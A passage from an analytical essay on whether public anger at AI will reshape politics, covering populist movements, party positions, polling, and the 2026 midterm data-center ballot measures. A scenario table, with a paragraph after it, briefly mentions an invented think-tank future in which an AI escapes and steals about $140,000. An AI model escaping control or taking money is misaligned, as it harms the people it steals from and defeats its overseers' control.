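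Hall also thinks the companies' offers are too small. Left-wing Democrats already call for rent control, state-run grocery stores and heavy taxes on wealth, though AI has barely disrupted the economy. He expects that mass layoffs would lead to demands for bans on AI in whole industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and taxes ten times heavier than the companies have proposed. Sanders already wants to tax away a share of AI companies' stock twenty times as large as Sam Altman has suggested.

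This is a good argument against expecting gratitude, but a weaker one for thinking that early payments make no difference. Someone with a secure income may be slower to join a protest, whoever designed the scheme. Hall favors commitments under which companies would automatically share profits and compensate workers once unemployment passed a set level. Such commitments would still need an agreed way to tell which job losses AI had caused.

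### AI as the main issue of 2028

McGuire makes the bolder prediction that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He concedes that this will sound absurd to most Americans, since AI played no part in the 2024 election. He bases the prediction on the speed of AI progress. If capabilities keep doubling every four months, the best models in November 2028 will be about 250 times as capable as those of spring 2026. He expects AI to affect voters personally, and not only through their jobs. It can also help criminals break into computers, guide an untrained person in making a dangerous virus, and let the government watch its citizens cheaply.

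But AI's capabilities are a poor guide to how much it will disrupt employment. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that leading models can finish about half the time. GO-Science reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. Over the same period, AI had hardly any visible effect on total US employment.

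The next 250-fold increase could still be different, because it would take the measure from 12 hours to 3,000, or about a year and a half of full-time work. An employer might find it much easier to do without a person if AI could complete a project of that length. McGuire's prediction also requires a huge change in voters' priorities, since very few people yet name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem.

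### A party that promises a ban

McGuire and Hall both describe pressure that builds among voters until politicians respond. In *Artificial Debates*, a radical party acts first. The author, who grew up in Hungary, thinks it naive to expect the public to spontaneously demand sensible rules, and gives three reasons why a campaign to ban AI would work.

A ban is easy to explain. A promise to stop AI from taking people's jobs is more memorable than a retraining program, much as "build a wall" was more memorable than a managed immigration policy. The author thinks social media has also made it harder for established politicians and newspapers to discredit a radical message.

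To gauge how voters might respond, the post cites a British survey that sorts people by their attitudes to AI. "Alarmed Populists", 97% of whom are concerned about AI, and "Disengaged Traditionalists", 83% of whom are, together make up 45% of the population. Even in the friendliest group, more people are concerned than excited, so few would turn out to defend a data center. The post concludes that the angry groups need only a movement to join and would mobilize at once.

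The last reason is that nobody has made the case for AI to the public. People hear that AI is inevitable and that it will take jobs, increase inequality and perhaps kill everyone, so a populist can simply ask why anyone is building it.

The argument about messages is the most convincing of the three. The argument about voters relies too much on opinions to predict what people will do. In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, so a party that promised strict rules could appeal to nearly everyone the radicals hoped to win, including people who use AI and would miss it. The author answers that the US once banned alcohol, which many people enjoyed. But that ban followed decades of campaigning, so it is weak evidence that voters would mobilize quickly.

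### Jobs and unrest in two sets of scenarios

Two institutions with less of a stake in predicting a revolt have also written scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *The future of AI* in 2025, which describes five futures with two endings each. The British government published its own scenarios in June 2026. The table shows what they describe happening to jobs and public opinion.

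| Scenario | Jobs | Public attitudes and unrest |
|---|---|---|
| CFG: Plateau | AI spreads slowly, and most people have time to adapt | In one ending, a wave of AI-driven hacking sets off protests in major capitals |
| CFG: Big AI | Many office workers struggle by 2028 | In one ending, economic frustration leads to protests |
| CFG: Diplomacy | A powerful new agent makes young workers doubt their skills | An AI escapes and steals about $140,000; millions of people later avoid AI |
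| CFG: Arms race | Entry-level programming jobs disappear first | Protesters demand openness about secret state projects, with little effect |
| CFG: Take-off | Unemployment jumps in 2029 where labor protection is weak | Protests erupt after terrorists release an AI-designed virus |
| GO-Science: Slow Burn | Losses are limited to junior and routine roles | Opposition is considerable, and populist parties campaign against AI |
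| GO-Science: Open Frontier | Exposed industries lay off staff, who often accept lower pay elsewhere | Opinion is mixed |
| GO-Science: Augmented Growth | Unemployment is stable and wages rise | Trust in AI is fairly high |
| GO-Science: Transformation Economy | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and half of those replaced find new work | There are large protests, populist parties campaign against AI, and it is the decisive political issue |
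| GO-Science: Take-Off | Unemployment rises above recession levels | There are mass protests |

In CFG's scenarios, governments react to frightening incidents much more than to layoffs. After the wave of hacking, the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of the largest models. After the AI escapes, the US president calls on companies to pause the release of new systems. In Big AI, protests over automation lead to no new law, and no populist party appears in any of the ten endings. These events are invented, but they show how a single disaster could lead to restrictions within weeks, even without job losses.

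GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario also fits poorly with the view that job losses come first. It has the smallest job losses of the five scenarios, yet populist parties still campaign against AI. Their opposition helps persuade some organizations not to use AI, which probably keeps job losses down. Transformation Economy is closer to Citrini's sequence, with mass layoffs from 2029 onward. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, so the worst losses could easily come after voters have chosen a government for up to five years.

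The British scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can use them to test their own policies. They therefore contain no new benefits, retraining or taxes that might calm people, and no British law that restricts AI. Populist parties can campaign, but the scenarios never show what would happen if one of them won. An annex also states the assumption that, in all five futures, neither regulation nor a public backlash has stopped AI from developing as described. Because the scenarios assume that the revolt fails, officials can't use them to predict how a real one would end. GO-Science acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, particularly if distrust led the government to intervene.

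## The view that existing parties will absorb the anger

Existing parties could take up anger about AI and fit it into their current disputes, without a new movement forming. Leicht makes this argument about the US in *AI & Jobs*, written soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. He expects Democrats to campaign against AI and the big technology companies, mainly over jobs, while Republicans hold their coalition together and point to the jobs that AI creates. AI would then deepen the divide between the parties without leading many voters to switch sides.

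### Why Democrats would take up the anger and Republicans would not

Leicht describes four forces that pull the parties in these directions. Many Democrats already campaign against large corporations and for workers' security, so attacking AI companies fits their existing message. It also helps them against Republicans who claim to speak for blue-collar workers. The administration has allied itself so publicly with technology executives that Democrats can easily accuse it of betraying those workers.

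Republicans would find it hard to respond by turning against AI themselves. Their coalition combines Trump's populist MAGA base with a group of technology investors and executives, and if the party broke with that group, it would lose donations and some young urban voters. Republicans also hold office while AI spreads, and Leicht compares them to a government that presides over high inflation, after which nobody believes its economic message.

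AI also threatens office work more than manual work and junior staff more than senior staff, so the people most at risk are young, urban and mostly Democratic. Republican politicians could dismiss the losses as a problem for blue cities. Leicht is unsure how much this matters, because fear of losing a job usually affects politics more than actual losses do, and the fear may spread to people whose jobs are safe.

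Finally, Republicans can argue that although AI eliminates some office jobs, building data centers creates blue-collar ones. Even a small number of new jobs would give the party headlines and campaign events, and it already praises factory work when it defends its tariffs.

Vice President JD Vance shows how a Republican can use populist distrust of AI companies to argue against regulating them. When the heads of AI companies asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse", according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He suspects that big companies want burdensome rules to shut out smaller competitors.

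If Leicht is right, policy could still change a great deal. A Democratic president who had promised to confront the AI companies might restrict them as severely as any leader from outside the party system. But the restrictions would depend on which party won, and the other party could reverse them four years later.

### Whether Democrats have claimed the issue

President Trump has acted much as Leicht expected. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. In *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) thought the order had clarified where the factions stood, though few leaders had yet taken a strong position.

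Democrats took longer to choose a side. In September, Winsor (2026) interviewed five Democratic pollsters and strategists for *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*. All five wanted the party to be more aggressive and blamed its hesitation partly on timid leaders and the industry's money. The reporter Anusha Mathur found the same caution when she sorted 256 members of Congress by their attitude to AI for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. After she asked them to check her work, she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". One of them, Dave Min of California, had warned earlier in the year that AI could lead to a revolution. The only Republican office to object wanted its member listed as very positive.

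Some people close to the Democratic Party think attacking technology companies would be a mistake. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, describes a report in which the Chamber of Progress, a center-left industry coalition, argues that this approach has already lost Democrats working-class voters and young men. The report cites polling from November 2025 in which "Big Tech" had a net favorability of −2, while seven of the largest technology companies averaged +34. The industry has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the poll is a year old, but the gap is large and suggests that voters can resent the industry while still liking the companies whose services they use.

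By late 2026 Democrats were taking up the issue anyway. In October, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that the party was turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. ABC News published *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) in November. In December, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party could not wait until 2028 to deliver limits on AI.

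In September, voters had not yet given Democrats credit for any of this. Leicht doubted that Republicans would do well once pollsters asked which party people trusted to stand up to AI developers. The closest test is a New York Times/Siena poll that asked whom voters trusted to handle AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans led 42% to 40%. The lead was within the margin of error, but Democrats were ahead on every other issue in the poll. Republicans trailed by 32 points among voters under 30 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64, which fits Leicht's point about who is most at risk.

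In a poll of battleground areas that Winsor cites, 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of big technology companies, social media and AI, which suggests that the issue was still open. In the same poll, 65% of voters agreed that AI executives are "part of a corrupt elite", a belief close to one half of Mudde's definition of populism.

### Sanders, Bannon and a coalition across parties

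If neither party owns the issue, people from both might unite against AI companies. On September 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on AI, organized the event. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the event also attracted actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, issued in March, lists 33 principles, starting with the demand that humanity remain in control.

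*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". In *The rise of AI populism* (The Mining Journal, 2026), the columnist Robert Reich argues that this could be the start of a larger change. He writes that both parties used to direct populist anger away from the corporate elites who paid for their campaigns. He thinks AI makes that harder because it enriches its backers while wages have fallen to a record low of 52.9% of the economy.

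The table compares what populists on each side have said they want.

| Subject | Left-wing populists | Right-wing populists |
|---|---|---|
| Power of AI companies | Too great | Too great |
| Data centers | Opposed | Opposed |
| Jobs | Fear layoffs and greater inequality | Fear that AI will displace American workers |
| China | A treaty to pause the most advanced AI | No American chips or technology for China |
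| First step | Negotiate with China's president while passing laws at home | Isolate China, then regulate at home |

The disagreement over China would be hard to settle. A treaty needs Beijing's cooperation, and a complete technological blockade would make that harder to get. China is also the main reason Republican leaders give for leaving AI companies alone. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the US, so a right-wing populist who sees China as the greater danger can return to the party's position. Even on domestic rules, Curi found that the speakers wanted stronger safeguards but did not agree on which ones.

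Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, maps six groups in American AI politics:

- The Tech Right wants one federal law to override state rules, and believes that regulation helps China and established companies.
- AI Safety, which has money from Anthropic, wants binding rules on the most advanced AI and tries to win over both parties.
- AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI. Their money comes from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.
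- MAGA Populists include the Republican voters who have turned against data centers.
- AI Ethics has influence but spends nothing on elections.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

In Gage's account, the AI Populists and MAGA Populists join in opposing the Tech Right over data centers. The AI Populists have organizations and money, while the MAGA Populists had no political fund of their own in 2026. One of the AI Populists' aims is to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry, so the better-organized half of this coalition is working toward the outcome Leicht predicts.

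Groups that try to bridge the divide have struggled to reach the right. Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but a source quoted in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) says nobody in the group has influence in the White House. Spitfire News attended one of its events, where the audience appeared to lean liberal. All three of the group's speakers had a background in left-wing organizing, while an organizer who is also a former correspondent for Bannon's podcast sat in a back corner and did not speak. Narrower alliances may be easier. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian lawmakers on surveillance, an issue on which the two factions have often agreed.

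The right has critics of AI in more powerful positions too. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes Senator Josh Hawley's attempt to turn Republicans against technology companies over children's safety, jobs and rising costs. Hawley may run for president in 2028, and his nomination would be stronger evidence against Leicht's forecast than any conference. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides conservatives into three camps and finds most of the skeptics in the religious and populist ones.

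However, in *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026), a senior editor at the same magazine, sees a consensus developing on the right that alarm about AI is foolish. He rejects that consensus but is embarrassed to agree with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein. His embarrassment suggests how party loyalty might absorb the issue. Once well-known liberals lead the warnings about AI, many conservatives have a reason to dismiss them.

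### How Congress divides

Votes and public statements in Congress offer a better test of the two views than speeches at a conference. Newsweek rated every sitting member from 1, an AI skeptic, to 5, an AI booster. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages are close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The averages on national security still differ by 0.5 points, with Republicans at 4.4 and Democrats at 3.9, according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026), compared with a gap of 1.67 on data centers.

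Mathur's count for NOTUS, from the middle of 2026, shows a much more partisan Congress. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15% of either party took the opposite side. Her method may help explain why the two results differ. She could classify only the 256 members who had said or done enough about AI, and they may be more partisan than their colleagues. She also counted support for building AI infrastructure as positive, so her partisan gap partly reflects the split over data centers.

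Worry about catastrophe appears to be less partisan. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* found that few members of Congress took the prospect of human-level AI seriously, and that ideology did not explain which ones did. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Both counts relied heavily on AI models to rate the politicians and used different scales, so comparing them can't show how fast opinion has changed.

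A realignment requires the parties to offer voters different things. Judging by Newsweek's averages, an angry voter has little reason to switch parties over jobs or safety. Data centers are probably the best opening for a realignment over AI in the US, because many Republican voters disagree with their own representatives about them. Voters in both parties mostly oppose data centers near them, according to NOTUS, and Newsweek cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed one in their own community.

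It also contradicts part of Leicht's forecast. He expected the parties to fight over jobs, with Republicans pointing to data centers as good news. Instead, Democrats have made data centers a symbol of tax breaks for billionaires and higher electricity bills for everyone else. Trump replied in August that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

Other Republicans have been more flexible. Before the midterms they proposed a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed to pass. Center for American Progress Action, a group aligned with the Democrats, accuses members of Congress of hypocrisy, saying they voted to block state and local AI rules for ten years and now campaign for "local control" of data centers. But such reversals also help a party keep voters it might otherwise lose.

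### Parties in other democracies

Countries with many parties give an anti-AI movement more ways into parliament. *Meeting the Coming Wave* examines whether any party has taken the opportunity. The researchers collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Brazil. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model identified 5,317 of these that connected AI with work. The model then recorded, without access to the speaker's party, whether each speech presented AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what response it proposed. When checked against 538 speeches coded by a person, the model correctly identified whether a speech was about AI and work 97.8% of the time.

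Most parties want to promote AI. Adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the responses they proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income, only 2.3%. The radical left was the clearest exception and the only group of parties that mainly proposed restriction. About nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat to workers. Greens also tended to see AI as a threat, but they were evenly divided between restricting and promoting it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often and on the whole favored adoption.

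The radical right's speeches closely resembled those of mainstream conservatives, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to support the radical right. At least 80% of the speeches presented AI as an opportunity and around a third as a threat. The researchers suggest that these parties are more comfortable talking about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about rights at work. For populist parties to campaign against AI, as they do in some of the British government's scenarios, either the radical right would have to change its position or the campaign would have to come from the left.

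Even the radical left has not made AI one of its main themes. Germany's Die Linke has described AI as a risk to workers and called for public rules on its use. But radical-left and green parties gave AI and work no more of their speaking time than other parties did, and possibly a little less. In early 2026 the subject took up about 0.6% of all speeches. Calls for restriction most often concerned copyright and the protection of creative work (36.1%), ahead of safeguards against job losses (27.2%).

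These figures cover only parties with seats in parliament, so they would miss a new anti-AI party that has none. Speeches are also an imperfect guide to what a party would do in power. Governing parties were somewhat more favorable to AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology and country, so a party that attacks AI in opposition may soften once in government. The pattern also predates any large wave of layoffs, and the researchers think such layoffs could give the radical right a reason to reconsider.

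### What has moved so far

A realignment depends on voters changing party, and so far politicians have moved much more than voters. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI, but within two years most members with a clear position had split along party lines. Polls from September 2026 show no similar shift among voters. Young people strongly prefer the Democrats on AI, but they were already an important part of the party's support, so this looks more like the deepening divide that Leicht describes than a realignment. The Democrats made large gains in the November midterms, but that was a single election, and the gains had many other causes.

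Republican voters who live near data centers are the group most likely to change sides. If they vote Democratic in 2028 because of AI and still do so in 2032 and 2036, that would be a realignment, though perhaps a small one. But the Republican Party has two years to turn against data centers before the next presidential election, and if it does, most of these voters will have no reason to leave.

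## Whether dislike of AI decides elections

A Republican who dislikes a nearby data center would change parties only if the issue mattered more to her than her other reasons for voting Republican. Polls leave little doubt that most Americans are wary of AI and don't want a data center nearby. The evidence that this changes how they vote is much weaker, and most of it comes from the midterm elections of November 3, 2026.

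### What people think of AI

Alberto's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* collects the main US polls published up to May 2026. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* and Semafor report two more, from YouGov and Gallup. The results depend a good deal on the question asked.

| Pollster | Published | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | September 2025 | 5,023 adults | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
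| NBC News | March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes, 34% the opposite |
| Politico/Public First | May 2026 | 2,035 adults | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 43% yes, 33% the opposite |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly? | Over 70% yes |
| Bentley University/Gallup | Mid-2026 | US adults | Does AI do more harm than good? | Nearly 40% yes |

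NBC and Politico asked almost the same question and got results 14 points apart, perhaps partly because a quarter of Politico's respondents took neither side, compared with fewer than a tenth of NBC's. Wording can make a large difference. In a January 2026 survey of 8,559 people, reported in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, but 44% were optimistic about its future development.

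Mentioning AI can also prompt worry. In March, 56% told Blue Rose they were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job because of AI in the next year. Only 52% were concerned about such a job loss for any reason, although that includes AI.

Opinion of AI is clearly getting worse, though some measures began to worsen later than others. In YouGov's polling, negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. The Bentley–Gallup figure was 31% in 2025, after improving for two years.

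Data centers are less popular than AI itself. In Gallup's poll of 1,000 adults, published in May 2026, 71% opposed building an AI data center in their area and about a quarter favored it. Gallup had never asked the question before that spring, but other polls show that local data centers have become less popular. Change Research found that opposition to local construction rose from 26% in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026. In Virginia, the share of voters comfortable with a data center nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026.

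Later polls differ on the level of opposition. In October, POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found 50% opposed to a data center within three miles of home, up from 28% in January. A CNBC poll the same month, summarized in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found 63% against a nearby data center and 13% in favor. Three weeks after the election, Rasmussen Reports found that 57% would oppose one in their area (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*). None of these polls found close to majority support.

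Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. But the parties have been moving apart on data centers. In Wisconsin, the share of Democrats who thought the costs of large data centers outweighed the benefits rose from 56% to 85% between October 2025 and February 2026, while the Republican share went from 53% to 55%. Environmental worries may explain some of this. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans are now very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and that Democrats account for much of the increase.

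*Artificial Debates* cites a survey in which far more Britons were concerned about AI than excited by it, which suggests that British opinion is much like American opinion. Opinion elsewhere is more hopeful. Axios cites Stanford data showing that in 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide expected AI to do more good than harm, up from 55% in 2024. A politician campaigning against AI would therefore find fewer sympathetic voters in many countries than in Britain or the US.

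### How important people say it is

Blue Rose, a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance in early 2026. AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, although an issue near the bottom of a list has a lot of room to rise.

Other measures before the election were low too. In September, AI's category stood at 1% on Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In October, 3% of voters told NBC that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that nobody would have given that answer in 2024.

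Blue Rose thinks rankings like these miss the connection voters make between AI and the cost of living. In its December 2025 survey, 64% said things in America are "rigged for the elite", including 41% of Trump voters. Some of them may report their anger about AI as concern about prices.

### The local ballot measures

On the day of the midterms, people in ten states also voted directly on data centers. Writing for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed data centers.

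In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures with his own tracker, and the restricting side won 46 of them. Most of the difference seems to come from Maine, where he found seven moratoriums and pauses. About 260,000 people voted across all 47 measures, and 73% chose the restricting side.

Wilmington, Ohio, shows how strong dislike of AI could be. In February its city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters still voted to overturn all four rezonings.

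The industry's one win, in Harwood, North Dakota, was a poor sign of support. About 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects, and the ballot text didn't mention data centers. Lundry found that the restricting side did best when the question was most concrete:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
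|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rules | 5 | 51% |

One further measure, in Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees from developers who wanted tax breaks, and it passed with 87%.

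Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a *Newsweek* webinar that there was little difference between how Republican and Democratic areas voted, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). CBS's exit poll helps explain why: 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. At those rates, about 70% of voters would be opposed in a hypothetical town of 70 Republicans and 30 Democrats. With the numbers reversed, about 80% would be, so the side favoring restrictions would win easily in both towns.

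These places were atypical, though, because most measures reach the ballot after a developer has proposed a data center or residents have organized against one, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Opposition in Ohio does extend beyond the towns that voted. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Six local votes earlier in 2026 had also gone against data centers. Three more are due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

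A more serious limit is that a ballot measure doesn't test salience, or how much an issue matters to voters compared with others. A voter who is already in the booth can oppose a data center without giving up her party or her position on immigration. The results are excellent evidence of opinion, and they show how people can restrict AI's growth without changing who governs, but they can't show that anyone chose a senator because of AI.

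Many of the votes were also about something other than AI. In a national survey that Lundry describes, voters most often named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid (15% each). New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town. People object to many kinds of large buildings in this way. Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI still affected how people saw data centers, and some focus group participants called them "soulless" places where nobody works.

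### Why one poll found 56% and another 1%

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major influence on their choice for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%, when voters in his firm's post-election survey said what had driven their vote.

Both numbers can be right, because the questions ask for different things. NBC's voters rated each issue separately, so they could call as many issues crucial or major as they liked. Government corruption scored 90%, the cost of living 89%, the war in Iran 74%, and immigration enforcement 73%. With AI's 56%, that makes

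90 + 89 + 74 + 73 + 56 = 382

so the average voter called almost four of these five issues crucial or major. When people must choose one reason, the shares can add up to only 100%. Imagine 100 voters who all consider AI a major factor and all consider prices a slightly bigger one. AI would score 100% on NBC's type of question and zero on the other.

In late October, a TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for asked 1,952 registered voters which issue mattered most in their vote and also asked them about the influence of candidates' positions on data centers. Only 3% chose data centers as their most important issue, ranking it 14th of 15. For the question about influence, TrueDot split the sample at random. One half was asked how much those positions influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". The other half was first asked whether the positions had influenced them at all, and 33%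 reported any influence.

Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points between two random groups of that size. The gap was 24 points, so the wording must have caused most of it. When pollsters ask how much something mattered, many people say it mattered somewhat, out of politeness or because the question suggests they should. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the comparison between the two groups is hard to bias because both saw a version of the same question.

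| What voters had to do | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say how much data centers influenced them | TrueDot, first half | 57% a lot or some |
| Rate AI and data centers as a factor | NBC exit poll | 56% crucial or major |
| First say whether data centers influenced them at all | TrueDot, second half | 33% reported some influence |
| Rate AI data centers as a factor | AP Voter Poll | About 25% crucial |
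| Rate AI and data centers as a factor | NBC exit poll | 23% crucial |
| Choose the most important issue | TrueDot | 3% |
| Say what drove their vote | Cygnal | 1% |

The two large Election Day surveys have similar results when they use the same wording, with 23% and about 25% of respondents calling the issue crucial. That is a substantial group, but when someone calls several issues crucial, the answers don't show which one would decide their vote if those issues favored different candidates.

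An issue can decide an election only if it leads people to choose a different candidate, or to vote when they would have stayed home. A lifelong Democrat may sincerely call data centers crucial and still vote as she would have anyway. But a voter who lists prices first and data centers fourth could switch parties because of data centers, if the parties seemed equally bad on the three issues he ranks higher. So even Cygnal's 1% isn't an upper limit on the share of voters the issue could sway.

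A small number of switchers can matter because each one takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 1% of all voters move from the Republican to the Democrat, the gap between the candidates changes by two points. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won his Senate race by about five points, so a switch by about 2.5% of voters, or one in forty, would have been enough to account for his lead. None of the exit polls could rule out a switch of that size.

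### The Democratic wave

Candidates who attacked data centers won some notable victories. Brown's advertisements called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio", and an August memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called the issue an anchor around Husted's neck. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews took a Senate seat from Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

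Some commentators gave the issue part of the credit for the Democrats' midterm win, as in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power has its own reasons to emphasize the issue, but the result suggests that Democrats were winning the argument about data centers by November. In September they had trailed slightly on AI in general.

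Democrats won almost everywhere, including many places where data centers were not an issue, so any subject they had talked about would have seemed to help them. They flipped more than 40 House seats and gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. They had been far ahead since at least the summer, when Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* put their lead at 53% to 42% and President Trump's approval at 39%. After the vote, PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported that most voters seemed exhausted by the president.

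The same problem affects an early count by Newsweek, which found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were AI boosters on its scorecard. Most Republicans in Congress favor data centers, so a random group of defeated Republicans would include many boosters too. If boosters made up much less than 87% of the Republicans who survived in equally competitive seats, the count would be some evidence that supporting AI hurt candidates.

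CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides some of the best evidence against a large effect on elections. Most voters who opposed a local data center chose Democrats, which CBS sees as a benefit to the party. Yet most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Opponents tended to vote for Democrats partly because Democrats already disliked data centers more.

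The evidence from advertising is mixed. *Newsweek* reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers. Just before the vote, campaign staff from both parties told the *New York Post* that these messages were performing badly. An analysis that circulated the day after the election found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't.

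That comparison may mostly reflect where the advertisements ran. A Democrat in a safe seat has no need to attack data centers, while one in a difficult Republican district might try any tactic. Reason suggests another explanation, that so many candidates had turned against data centers that Democrats found it hard to stand out. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, for example, had become more skeptical of them before he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt new approvals. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more skeptical and won.

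If both candidates adopt the popular position on AI, the issue can't decide who wins, but it has already changed what the winner is likely to do. Election results therefore tend to understate the political effect of a grievance that politicians take seriously. In the scenarios, restrictions on AI could come about this way, less visibly than through a populist victory. Abbott and Shapiro had both begun moving toward restrictions before anyone voted.

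Blue Rose has stronger evidence that a populist message about AI can persuade people. It combined experiments on more than a thousand political videos made between January 2025 and March 2026, and measured how much each one raised support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support more than videos on other topics. One warned that AI would eliminate most jobs, promised a guaranteed job and protected income to anyone it displaced, and said corporations and billionaires would pay.

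These tests measure opinion during a survey, before viewers have heard the other side's reply or had weeks to forget what they watched. They also concern a different complaint from the one that dominated the 2026 campaign, when Democrats attacked data centers over bills and tax breaks much more than they promised to protect people from losing their jobs to AI. The videos may show what a party could gain from a campaign it hasn't yet run.

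### The super PACs

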